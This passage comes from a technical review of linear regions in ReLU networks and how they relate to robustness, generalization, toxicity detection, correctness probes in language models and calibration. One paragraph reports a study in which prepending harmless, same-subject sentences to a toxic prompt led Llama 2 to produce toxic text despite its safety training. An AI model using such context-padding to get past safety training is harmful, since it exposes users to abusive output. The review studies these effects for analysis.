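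The proof of a direct consequence for adversarial examples covers only networks with a single input. Suppose that the data is spread evenly over an interval of length 10 and that the output at some input is above 1, with the decision boundary at 0. If TV, the average steepness of the output over the data, is at most 0.1, the output can change by at most 1 over the whole interval, so it stays above 0 and the predicted class stays the same. This argument works because a path between two points on a line passes through every point between them. With more than one input, the output can drop steeply in a narrow channel that contains almost no data and so barely affects the average.

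For networks with more inputs, Patel and Montúfar suggest that a low TV makes attacks harder because most attacks follow the gradient. This doesn't guarantee safety, since an attack can fail because the gradient is too small to follow, even when a nearby input would change the network's answer.

### Local complexity and the rank of features

The other main bound concerns how many directions in input space a layer responds to. The local rank of a layer is the average number of independent directions in which its values change when the input changes slightly. For a network with d inputs, Patel and Montúfar state that

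LC ≤ d · C · G · Σ_l √(local rank of layer l),

where C = 1/(√(2π) σ) and G limits the size of the gradients. If a network learns to ignore most directions, the ranks fall and so does the limit on LC.

The bound is wrong for very wide layers. For example, a network with one input, 100 hidden units that all compute ReLU(x), output weights of 0.01 and data close to zero has an LC of about 100C, but the stated limit is 20C. The error comes from confusing the largest row of a matrix with the sum of its rows. Replacing d with the square root of each layer's width, inside the sum, corrects the bound. The original version still holds for typical image networks, since d = 784 is far more than the square root of a layer width of 200.

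In an experiment with random Gaussian data, LC and local rank fell together late in training, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.99 depending on the layer, but the relationship was more complicated on MNIST.

### Boundaries that move away late in training

Patel and Montúfar wanted to explain a finding in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024). Late in training, the number of linear regions near the data dropped sharply while the networks became more robust to attack. The boundaries between regions gathered around the decision boundary and left the function almost flat near the data. Humayun and colleagues connect this with grokking, in which a network suddenly becomes more accurate on new data, or more robust, long after it has fitted its training data.

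Patel and Montúfar saw the same pattern in a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images. They initialized its weights at twice the usual size, a common choice in grokking research. LC and TV fell together late in training, and accuracy on attacked images rose.

With initial weights of the usual size, LC still fell and robustness still rose, but TV sometimes increased. Patel and Montúfar attribute this to growth in M, the amplification by later layers, so the bound could hold even when TV and LC moved in opposite directions. This is some evidence that LC measures something the average slope does not.

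Similar trends appeared on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but fully connected networks perform poorly on both. The experiments also follow networks through long training runs, during which many things change. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, is one possible common cause. In networks with 1,000 hidden units, stronger weight decay generally led to a lower final LC.

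### Equal accuracy with different regions

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on MNIST. They trained them without extra techniques, with batch normalization, and with dropout, using two learning rates for each. All six test accuracies were between 97.5% and 98.3%, but the networks' linear regions differed greatly.

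Batch normalization produced regions with the smallest Chebyshev radii. It also gave the highest accuracy at both learning rates, though only by 0.1 percentage points. Dropout narrowed the regions at the decision boundary and made regions containing test images less likely to include a decision boundary. It also made the hyperplanes around a region more nearly parallel, while batch normalization made them more nearly perpendicular. Zhang and Wu suggest that such differences could affect robustness. Their results give no reason to prefer larger regions for accuracy.

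In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) compared a measure of regions with a measure of slope across thousands of fully connected image classifiers, most of which had fitted their training data perfectly. For the region measure, they shifted an image sideways step by step until it returned to its starting position, and counted how often hidden units switched. The slope measure was the Jacobian norm, the overall size of the derivatives of the class probabilities with respect to the input.

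Novak and colleagues followed ellipses through input space, some random and others passing through three training images. They found that the Jacobian norm and the number of linear regions crossed were both lower near training images than elsewhere. But they identified only the Jacobian norm as correlating with generalization, meaning accuracy on new data. The norm was higher after training on random labels and lower after training with data augmentation, and it also helped predict errors on individual test images.

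Part of this success probably comes from the softmax output. With two classes, the Jacobian norm is

√2 · p(1 − p) · ‖gradient of the lead‖,

where p is the confidence. It is therefore small whenever the network is very confident. Novak and colleagues report that the same measure computed from the logits, which leaves out the factor p(1 − p), predicted test performance less well. The slope still adds something. In the small network, the inputs (4, −1) and (5, −4) have the same confidence of 0.98, but their Jacobian norms are 0.056 and 0.025.

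Low density is not always a sign of learned behaviour either. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined a network that controls a simulated running robot. In two-dimensional slices through the network's input space, the points the trained robot visited lay in areas of low density, but so did points reached by random actions.

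### Large regions in failed networks

A network that ignores its input is perfectly stable, and it has no region boundaries that affect its output. Large regions can therefore be a sign of failure, as two studies from 2026 show.

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* compares networks trained with labels to self-supervised networks, which learn without labels to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. Contrastive methods, such as SimCLR and MoCo, also push the features of different images apart, while self-distillation methods, such as SimSiam and BYOL, do not. The table gives results for MNIST, with regions counted on a two-dimensional slice through three images.

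| Training method | Accuracy | Regions | Mean area | Mean eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with labels | 88.0% | 12,817 | 0.116 | 0.752 |
| SimCLR | 83.5% | 4,297 | 0.336 | 0.763 |
| MoCo | 66.4% | 8,731 | 0.164 | 0.770 |
| SimSiam | 79.2% | 3,653 | 0.399 | 0.773 |
| BYOL | 67.7% | 3,730 | 0.392 | 0.799 |

These results don't support the paper's conclusion that such measures can be reliable indicators of performance. SimSiam and BYOL have almost the same number of regions, but their accuracies differ by more than 11 percentage points. Compared with SimCLR, MoCo has twice as many regions and is much less accurate, while the classifier has three times as many and is more accurate.

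The mean area adds almost no information beyond the count, because the regions divide up a slice of roughly fixed size. Multiplying the two gives between 1,430 and 1,500 for every row. Eccentricity should distinguish long regions from compact ones, but it can fail to because the paper calculates it from the sides of an upright rectangle drawn around each region. The rectangle around a thin strip at 45 degrees is a square, so the strip would count as perfectly compact.

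The region count was more useful as an early warning of collapse, in which a network gives nearly the same features to every image. In one experiment, removing a part of SimSiam that normally prevents collapse caused the network to collapse. Within about 150 training steps, only around 5% of the original regions remained. The usual warning sign is a fall in the spread of the features, which began only around step 400.

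Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, caused networks to fail by making the task harder. They gave random labels to random points in a square and trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorize the labels. They enumerated the regions exactly before training and after 50,000 passes through the data.

| Training points | Regions before training | Regions after training |
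|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 |

The network trained on 10,000 points failed to form a useful decision boundary. Its regions were on average about 60 times as large as those of the network trained on 200 points. The larger dataset's extra weight updates per pass do not explain the difference, because the 10,000-point network already had only 44 regions after 1,000 passes, when it had received about as many updates as the 200-point network received in total.

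The size of the drop depended on the training method. With 5,000 points and 10,000 passes, the standard optimizer left 452 regions, while plain stochastic gradient descent left 962. In networks with three inputs, the number of regions also fell as the number of points grew, but much less. These experiments show that a low count can mean either a simple solution or no solution. They used random labels, which contain no pattern to learn, so they don't show how the count changes when a realistic task becomes harder.

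### Boundaries that barely matter

A count gives every region equal weight. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders et al., 2022) questions whether the exact number of regions is a good measure of complexity and proposes a more robust one. If the small network's f_A were h1 + 0.001·h3, the network would still have seven regions. But crossing the line x1 + x2 = 2 would change the slope of f_A by only 0.001 in each input direction, so f_A would behave almost identically in regions 110 and 111. LC has the same weakness, because it measures how strongly a unit responds to the input but not how much the output depends on that unit.

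One remedy is to weight each boundary by how much the slope changes there. Novak and colleagues describe such a measure, which adds up the changes in the network's derivatives along a path. They counted transitions instead, partly because the weighted version required too much computation.

Another approach is to ignore region boundaries and measure only the decision boundary. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimate how much of the decision boundary lies near the data. They draw 100,000 random points from small cubes around training images and apply a quick attack with a tiny step to each. The share of points that change class is roughly proportional to the amount of decision boundary in the cubes. They also measure around points where the class changes on a straight line between two training images of different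 classes.

Ten networks were trained at each dropout rate tested, from 0 to 0.5. The table shows the average results for some of the networks.

| Network and data | Dropout rate with best accuracy | Boundary near training images | Boundary between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.4 | Lowest at 0.3 | Rises |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 to 0.4 | Lowest near 0.3 | Rises slightly |
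| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 to 0.5 | Lowest at 0.2 to 0.3 | Rises slightly |
| Fully connected, MNIST | About 0.1 | Lowest at 0.1 to 0.15 | Falls or rises, depending on the optimizer |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | Near the peak in the last column | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Peaks near 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35 | Rises and falls repeatedly | Low at the accuracy peaks |

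For convolutional networks, the best accuracy came at or just after the point where the training images had the least decision boundary around them. The pattern was less stable for fully connected networks. On Fashion-MNIST, the best accuracy came at a maximum of the other measurement.

Burfitt and colleagues conclude that the best networks tend to occur at a turning point of one of the two curves. This is a weak rule for choosing a network because the turning point can be a peak or a trough in either curve, and you need to know the accuracies to tell which matters. The attack also works poorly where gradients are close to zero, which they observed at inputs far from the decision boundary in networks trained well past their best point. The method could therefore underestimate how much boundary such networks have.

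### What happens when researchers change the regions

Most of this evidence is correlational. Zhang and Wu changed the training technique, Burfitt and colleagues changed the dropout rate, and Novak and colleagues compared networks with many different settings. Any of these differences could have affected accuracy or robustness through something other than the regions. Only two of the methods discussed so far deliberately move region boundaries, and they move them in opposite directions.

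In *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, Wei, Qi and Shen (2026) pull boundaries towards the data. They penalize large values at the inputs to the ReLUs early in training, and weaken the penalty as training goes on. A unit's value divided by the length of its gradient is the distance to its boundary, so a small value tends to mean a nearby boundary. They prove that a boundary close enough to a data point must cut through the point's neighbourhood and create at least one more region there.

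On two-dimensional toy data, the penalty increased the number of regions and improved test accuracy during most of training. On ImageNet, networks with the penalty learned faster at first, but their final accuracy was about the same as that of ordinary networks or slightly higher. Wei and colleagues could not count regions at that scale, so something other than additional regions may explain the faster start. For example, a network can satisfy the penalty by shrinking its weights and offsets, which reduces both the values and the gradients without necessarily bringing any boundary closer. The penalty also sped up early training in a vision transformer, which has no exact linear regions.

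The maximum margin regularizer of Croce and colleagues does the reverse. Its term for region boundaries made stability much easier to prove but barely changed the distance at which attacks succeeded. Together, the two interventions suggest that accuracy does not depend on large regions around the data, and that large regions help verification more than they help actual robustness.

This favours the view that large regions are mostly a by-product of a smooth function. Patel and Montúfar's theory also supports this view, because it links LC to robustness through the gradients of the hidden units. When they mapped only those gradients, ignoring how close each unit was to switching, the map still resembled the pattern of regions. Daroczy (2020), in *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks*, also found that simple bounds based on the weights and the number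 of active units were associated with the gap between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The main evidence against this view is the experiment in which LC fell and robustness rose although the average slope did not fall. But comparing LC with slope alone is unfair, because doubling all the logits doubles both the slope and the lead of the predicted class without making any input easier to attack. The lead divided by the slope, as in the local decision distance d_D, does not change with such scaling. A fairer test would compare networks with similar ratios but regions of different sizes.

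## Do these measures apply to transformers and smooth activations?

Transformers have no exact linear regions, so the certified radii and the theorems about neighbouring regions don't apply to them. Researchers can still record which units are on and how close each one is to switching. These records have worked well for sorting texts by subject and tone, which is a different task from finding wrong answers. The evidence on finding wrong answers comes from the positions of hidden activations, and a linear classifier using those positions did as well as more elaborate geometric methods.

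### Where the exact regions disappear

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. In each layer, attention mixes information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately.

For token i, attention computes a weighted average a_1 v_1 + … + a_i v_i over the tokens up to and including i. Each v_j is a linear function of token j's vector, but the weights a_j come from a softmax of products of token vectors. Both a_j and v_j therefore depend on the input, so the average is generally not affine, even on a small region of inputs. Layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard length, isn't affine either, because doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged.

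The MLP would have exact regions if it used ReLUs, but many language models use smooth activation functions. Two common ones are

GELU(u) = u Φ(u)  and  Swish(u) = u σ(ηu),

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), and η is a positive constant. Both resemble a ReLU with a rounded corner, so there is no exact point at which the formula changes.

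### A unit that is partly on

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, treat a smooth unit as a mixture of on and off. A ReLU chooses between two affine functions, 0 and u. Let p be the weight on the second, so that the output is p·u. A ReLU picks the p that maximizes p·u, which is 1 if u is positive and 0 if u is negative. Balestriero and Baraniuk add a reward for indecision, the entropy H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and maximize

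β p u + (1 − β) H(p),

where β lies between 0 and 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = ηu with η = β/(1 − β), so p = σ(ηu) and the output is u σ(ηu). This is exactly Swish. As β approaches 1, Swish turns into a ReLU. As β approaches 0, p approaches 1/2 for every input and the unit becomes linear.

The weight p is also the probability that the layer's input came from the "on" distribution, in a statistical model with one Gaussian distribution of inputs for each of the unit's two states. It concerns only the unit's state, not whether the network's answer is right. GELU has the same form, with Φ(u) in place of σ(ηu). The table shows Swish with η = 1.

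| u | ReLU | Probability of on | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0.018 | −0.072 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.269 | −0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.982 | 3.928 |

With smooth units, every input belongs partly to every activation pattern. Suppose the three hidden units of the seven-region network use Swish with η = 1. At the input (2, 2), all three have u = 2, so each is on with probability 0.88. If we treat the units as independent, the pattern 111 has a weight of 0.88³ = 0.68, and the other seven patterns have a total weight of 0.32. Even 001, which no input has in the ReLU network, has a weight of about 0.01. The output is the weighted average of the eight patterns' affine functions, and A's lead over B falls from 1 with ReLU to 0.76.

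Instead of a sharp boundary, the region has a band across which the unit's probability of being on changes gradually. This probability lies between 0.05 and 0.95 when |ηu| is below 2.94. If w is the unit's weight vector, the band extends 2.94/(η‖w‖) to either side of the surface u = 0. In the example, the band extends 2.08 to either side of the line x1 + x2 = 2, so it contains (2, 2), which is 1.41 from the line. Larger weights make the band narrower and the unit more like a ReLU.

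The band retains some information about how close the input is to the boundary. This was part of Balestriero and Baraniuk's aim, as they note that a hard choice of region doesn't record it. They tested whether weight vectors at right angles to one another improve accuracy, which is another consequence of their theory, but not whether the on-probabilities predict mistakes. A penalty that encouraged right angles raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.3% to 84.0% at one learning rate.

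The averaged affine function can't replace the exact one in a safety guarantee, because it gives the right output but the wrong slope. For a Swish unit with η = 1 at u = 2.4, the averaged slope is p = 0.917, but the output actually rises at a rate of 1.10 because p also grows with u. The local decision distance d_D depends on the slope, so computing it from the averaged function doesn't give a certified radius. Methods that bound the output over a whole ball of inputs don't need exact regions, which is why verification tools can still handle small transformers.

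Smooth activations don't prevent overconfidence far from the training data. Along almost any ray, each unit's probability of being on tends to 0 or 1, so a Swish network without normalization eventually behaves like a ReLU network.

### Telling toxic text from harmless text

Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, apply the spline account to the language models Llama 2 and Mistral. They call the piecewise affine formula exact for these models' MLPs, but it isn't, because each unit outputs Swish(w·x)(v·x) for input x. Swish is not piecewise affine, and even with a ReLU in its place, the output would be quadratic in x wherever the unit is on.

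Only the first factor remains, the gate, which is on when w·x is positive. The gates in these models have no offsets, so their boundaries all pass through the origin and divide the space of token vectors into cones. Rescaling a vector keeps it in the same cone, so normalizing its length doesn't change which gates are on.

Balestriero and colleagues summarize each layer by seven numbers:

- the share of gates that are on for a token, given as the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation over all tokens in the text, and
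- the distance from a token's vector to the nearest gate boundary, given as the minimum, mean and standard deviation over the tokens.

The second group is a version of the region distance d_B, measured separately inside each layer. This distance doesn't indicate how many words of the text one could safely change. The smaller Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) has 32 layers and therefore 224 features. The largest has 80 layers and 560 features.

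A simple classifier then learns from labelled examples which feature values go with toxic text. The harmless examples were general documents, questions and inoffensive Wikipedia comments. The toxic ones were abusive comments and the same general documents with one toxic sentence inserted at a random place. The table compares the results with those of six existing toxicity classifiers, all smaller language models trained for the task.

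| Classifier | AUROC | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, all layers, linear classifier | 0.992 | 0.061 |
| Mistral 7B, all layers, linear classifier | 0.985 | 0.066 |
| Llama 2 7B, first three layers, random forest | 0.947 | 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B, first three layers, random forest | 0.937 | 0.006 |
| Best existing classifier | 0.821 | 0.008 |
| Worst existing classifier | 0.652 | 0.008 |

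(The paper's text gives 0.957 for the three-layer Llama version.) The first few layers contain enough information for a fairly good detector, so the detector can run before the model has processed the whole prompt.

The comparison favours the new method, because its classifiers were trained on examples from this collection, while the existing classifiers were trained mostly on short comments. None of the baselines used Llama 2's ordinary activations, so the experiment doesn't show that gates and boundaries add anything to those activations.

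The classifier may also have learned to recognize where a text came from. The same features identified a text's source, such as computer code, patents or medical abstracts, with AUROCs mostly above 0.98. In the main toxicity test, the general questions appeared only among the harmless examples, so recognizing a question was enough to classify it correctly. In a version of the task described in an appendix, which explicitly includes clean Wikipedia comments among the harmless texts, the linear classifier for Llama 2 scored only 0.898.

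The features reached an average AUROC of 0.9988 on a public competition to label abusive Wikipedia comments, compared with 0.9885 for the best entry. For the general "toxic" label, they reached 0.9999. This is surprisingly high for labels made by human raters, especially as Balestriero and colleagues found mislabelled comments in the training data.

Gaines and Bi list this study among the applications of polyhedral regions, but it classifies the content of a text, such as whether a comment is abusive, and doesn't measure whether a model's answer is right. The distance features also didn't appear especially valuable. When the researchers used one feature at a time to identify a text's source, the minimum distance to a boundary was slightly less informative than the others.

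For the paper's other safety result, the researchers counted, for each token, how many earlier tokens had an attention weight of at least a tenth of the largest weight. Adding harmless sentences on the same subject before a toxic prompt raised this count, and Llama 2 then produced toxic text despite its safety training. Adding unrelated sentences changed neither the count nor the safe response. The researchers also prove that the maximum number of MLP regions the attention output can reach grows exponentially with such a count, but they didn't measure whether the model entered new regions.

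### Groups of regions as units of meaning

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) uses linear regions to explain what a network has learned. Researchers usually interpret single units or directions, which are weighted combinations of units. But one unit can respond to unrelated things, such as dog noses and metal poles in the image classifier InceptionV1. A direction's meaning can also change with the size of the activations. When the team enlarged the hidden activations from a photograph of a cougar without changing their direction, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah.

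Black and colleagues call linear regions polytopes and propose groups of nearby polytopes as the unit of meaning. The network usually computes similar functions in neighbouring polytopes, so inputs in the same group should have similar meanings. Black and colleagues divide a hidden layer's activation space instead of the original input space, and test three predictions.

The first is that each group of regions has a single meaning. They recorded on/off patterns for tokens in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and clustered them by Hamming distance. Some clusters in early layers contained variants such as "http" and "https". In later layers, some contained different terms for patients in medical trials. But directions found by a standard method also mostly had one meaning, so this test didn't favour regions over directions. GPT-2 uses GELU, so these patterns record only the sign of each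 unit's input and don't define exact regions.

The second prediction is that boundaries are denser between inputs with different meanings. In InceptionV1, the density between two images was measured as the Hamming distance between their patterns divided by the distance between their activations. It was higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output, and was absent in an untrained network.

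The third is that a direction keeps its meaning until it crosses many boundaries. The evidence for this was mixed. Boundaries were densest when the researchers shrank an activation vector to about half its length, but the predicted class also changed at large scales, where there were few boundaries. This is possible because the answer can change even after a ray enters its last region, as it does on the ray s·(0.01, 1) in the network with seven regions.

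One objection in the online discussion of the essay was that transformers normalize vectors before using them. If rescaling can move a vector into another region, a network should tend to store information in directions, which rescaling doesn't change. Sharkey called this reasonable but replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions. He also pointed out that regions essentially become directions if all boundaries pass through the origin. The gates in Llama 2 and Mistral are an example of this within a single layer.

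Another objection was that explanations based on directions don't assume a linear network. Researchers can interpret the directions before and after a nonlinear step, then study how the step connects them. Even a randomly initialized ReLU network has regions, so their existence doesn't make them useful for explanation. Black and colleagues were themselves unsure whether the benefits justified the added complexity. By 2025, Sharkey was working on a different approach, which he described in episode *41* (2025) of the podcast AXRP as breaking up a network's parameters instead of its activations.

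### Correctness signals in language models

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models a question with a correct or incorrect answer and recorded the hidden vector at the last token. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, to predict whether the answer was correct. The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Across 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97.

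They also tested whether more geometric methods could do better. They first reduced the vectors to the eight dimensions most closely related to the correctness labels. One comparison gave these results.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.773 |
| Distance to the average correct and average incorrect vector | 0.771 |
| Average of several methods | 0.764 |
| Vote of the ten nearest examples | 0.748 |
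| Local density of correct and incorrect examples | 0.701 |

The geometric methods did little or no better than the linear probe. Across nine models, distance to the two averages (centroids) scored between 0.003 below the probe and 0.020 above it. Distance to the nearest convex hull scored below the probe on every model, by 0.022 to 0.051. Cho and colleagues write that all the geometric classifiers they compared across these models came within 0.02 of the probe, but their own convex hull results contradict this.

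The probe and the centroids probably agree because correct and incorrect answers form two groups of similar shape with different centres. The points equally far from both centres form a hyperplane, and a linear probe finds nearly the same one. Cho and colleagues say local density did poorly because the groups have similar densities. But comparing densities should also reveal a difference in position, so a better explanation may be that density is hard to estimate in eight dimensions from limited data.

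These results describe the geometry of hidden activations, not of linear regions, since none of the methods used a region boundary, an on/off pattern or a distance to switching. The results show that a model's internal vectors contain information about correctness and that a flat boundary is enough to extract it. The gate pattern of the next MLP depends only on the vector that enters it, so it can't contain more information than that vector, though it might make the information easier for a simple classifier to use. A shift between two centres changes the pattern only if it pushes some gates across zero. Cho and colleagues didn't test whether it does, and neither the toxicity study nor the polytope essay tested whether patterns predict a language model's mistakes.

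Internal vectors improve on the model's own stated confidence for some questions but not others. The next table compares the centroid method for Qwen2-7B with the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct.

| Questions | Model's own probability | Distance to centroids |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
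| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

The internal signal was far better on misconceptions, which the model tends to believe, but about equal on ordinary questions. The method also needs correctness labels. On TruthfulQA, simple scores that used no labels, such as the length of the vector or its distance from common clusters, reached only 0.51 to 0.62. CCS, an earlier method that also works without labels, looks for a truth direction in contrasting pairs of statements. It reached 0.54 to 0.85 on the four models compared, but the probe trained with labels beat it on all four.

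A probe can fail when the type of question changes. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on the other three sets, depending on the model. On HaluEval, which has a different format, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, below chance, although probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.99. Training on several sets raised the average on an unseen set to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models tested, but only to between 0.50 and 0.56 for the older GPT-2 models. The researchers supplied the answers in all these tests, and Cho and colleagues leave open whether the probes work on answers that a model writes freely.

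## What must a geometric score satisfy to serve as a quality rating?

A geometric score can serve as a quality rating only if it depends solely on the function the network computes and its values have been matched to error rates measured on labelled data. Many of the scores discussed so far fail the first condition, because they can change while every output stays the same. Any score can meet the second, but the measured error rates apply to new inputs only if those inputs come from the same source as the labelled data.

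### A unit that does nothing

If we add a fourth hidden unit, ReLU(x1 − 2.9), to the network with seven regions and give it an outgoing weight of zero, the network's output stays the same for every input. But the line x1 = 2.9 becomes a region boundary that cuts three of the seven regions in two, and every activation pattern becomes one bit longer. At (3, 1), the region distance d_B falls from 1 to 0.1.

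The margin theorem's certified radius also falls from 1 to 0.1. The nearest change of class is 1.5 away with or without the extra unit, so the smaller radius is still a valid guarantee, but a weaker one.

Hamming distances can change even when the regions do not. Suppose we replace h1 with two identical copies, each with half of h1's outgoing weight. Every boundary and output stays the same, but the patterns on opposite sides of the line x1 = 0 now differ in one more bit. The distance between 010 and 110 rises from 1 to 2. In the density score of Ji and colleagues, with a width of 1, the weight between these two regions falls from 0.61 to 0.14.

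Trained networks probably contain many boundaries that hardly matter. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* cites pruning as evidence, since it can remove parts of a network with little loss of accuracy.

### Weighting each boundary by its effect

Weighting each boundary by the change in slope across it, as in the path measure that Novak and colleagues describe, removes the effect of a unit that does nothing. For a single output f, multiply the area of each face by the length of the jump in the gradient there, and add up the results:

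HTV(f) = Σ over faces of (length of the gradient jump) × (area of the face).

*Measuring Complexity of Learning Schemes Using Hessian-Schatten Total Variation* (2021) derives this quantity from the second derivatives of f, which are zero inside every region and concentrated on the faces. *Quasi-norms on ℝ^d* (2026) explains why one number per face is enough. The affine functions on either side of a face agree on it, so the jump in the gradient must be perpendicular to the face.

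In two dimensions the faces are line segments. For A's lead over B in the small network, the three boundaries inside the square with corners (−1, −1) and (4, 4) have lengths 5, 5 and 5.66, and the gradient jumps across them have sizes 1, 1 and 1.41. The weighted total is 5 + 5 + 8 = 18. The idle unit's boundary at x1 = 2.9 adds 5 to the total length but nothing to the weighted total, because the gradient doesn't change there.

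*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* proposes a measure that doesn't require listing faces. It is the area between the network's output along a straight line joining two inputs and a linear interpolation of its values at the two ends. From (0.5, 1) to (3, 1), this area is 0.5 for A's lead. With the idle unit, the path crosses three regions instead of two, but the area is still 0.5.

The two kinds of measure also behave differently in real networks. The same paper reports tests on ResNets of increasing width, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels corrupted. As width increased, the density of regions rose steadily, while the area rose and then fell, closely following the test error once the networks were large enough to fit the training data. The paper offers the area as a check on region density, not as a new way to predict accuracy.

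For a single prediction, a program can check whether the affine function is the same on both sides of the nearest wall and skip the wall if it is. This restores d_B at (3, 1) to 1. Skipping a wall where the function changes only slightly would invalidate the guarantee unless the calculation allows for how much faster the lead could shrink beyond the wall.

### The scale of the logits

Dividing both logits of the original network by 10 leaves the regions, d_B, d_D and the accuracy unchanged. But A's lead at (3, 1) shrinks from 3 to 0.3, and the confidence falls from 0.953 to 0.574.

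If the network is right on about 95% of inputs with this lead, the original version is calibrated there and the new version's confidence is far too low. If it is right on only 57%, the new version is calibrated. A score computed only from regions and margins is the same for both versions, so region geometry alone cannot determine calibration.

The score doesn't change, which is an advantage for ranking predictions because the answers are no better or worse than before. The weighted boundary total does change, falling from 18 to 1.8, and so does the average slope.

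### Norms and units

A distance also depends on the norm used to measure changes to the input. The input (2, 2) has a region distance of 1.41 in the Euclidean norm and 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, while (1.2, 5) has a distance of 1.2 in both. The input (2, 2) therefore looks safer than (1.2, 5) in the Euclidean norm but less safe in the ℓ∞ norm.

Changing units has the same effect. Suppose x2 is a length in metres, and a developer converts the network to centimetres by dividing all the weights on x2 by 100. The answers stay the same, but the input (3, 1) becomes (3, 100), which is 100 units away from the wall x2 = 0, and its d_B rises from 1 to 2. The input (1.5, 3) becomes (1.5, 300), and its d_B stays at 1.5, so the two inputs swap places in the ranking.

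Distances depend on the units of each input feature. This is largely not a problem for images, because all pixels share one scale, but a patient's record may combine an age in years with a dose in milligrams. A distance-based rating therefore has to be reported with its norm and units. Activation patterns and softmax confidence don't depend on either.

### Turning a score into an error rate

A user cannot tell from a region distance of 1 how often the network is wrong. To find out, a developer can group held-out labelled examples by score and count the errors in each group. If 10 of the 200 examples in a group are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true rate is within 8.7 percentage points of this estimate with a probability of at least 90%, so precise estimates require a lot of data.

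Temperature scaling is a simpler way to calibrate softmax confidence, because it fits only one number to the held-out data. If the original small network was calibrated, fitting the temperature of the version with smaller logits should give T = 0.1, which restores the original confidences.

A score can give the correct error rate without being useful, just as a classifier can be calibrated while ignoring its input. A risk-coverage curve shows whether the score separates good answers from bad ones. Coverage is the share of inputs the network answers, starting with those the score rates most reliable, and risk is the error rate on the inputs it answers.

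Suppose a score ranks ten answers from most to least reliable, and the sixth, ninth and tenth are wrong. The risk is 0% at 50% coverage, 12.5% at 80% and 30% at 100%. The average risk over all ten coverage levels is 9.6%. If the first answer were wrong instead of the sixth, the average would be 32.4%, because the first answer is included at every level.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove which order is best. Let c_j be the expected loss of the answer in place j, which is its probability of being wrong if every error costs the same. For n answers, the expected average risk is

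(1/n) Σ_j w_j c_j,  where w_j = 1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n.

The weights w_j decrease with j, so the answers with the smallest expected loss should come first. A geometric score therefore does well on this test if it puts the answers in that order, whether or not it is a probability.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) treats it as a complement to methods that estimate a model's uncertainty.

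The method needs a number that measures how badly a label fits an input. With two classes, d_D could supply one, with a minus sign for the predicted class and a plus sign for the other. At (3, 1), the misfit would be −1.5 for A and 1.5 for B. The procedure is then to

- compute the misfit of the true label for each of n held-out examples,
- sort these values and take the one in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, and
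- give each new input every label whose misfit is at most the threshold.

With 99 held-out examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest misfit. If the new example comes from the same source, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. With a threshold of 1, the set for (3, 1) would contain only A, and with a threshold of 2 it would contain both classes.

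The guarantee holds for any measure of misfit, although a poor measure produces larger sets. The guarantee is only an average over inputs. Barber and colleagues cite a result showing that a useful guarantee for each input separately is impossible without further assumptions.

### When the data shift

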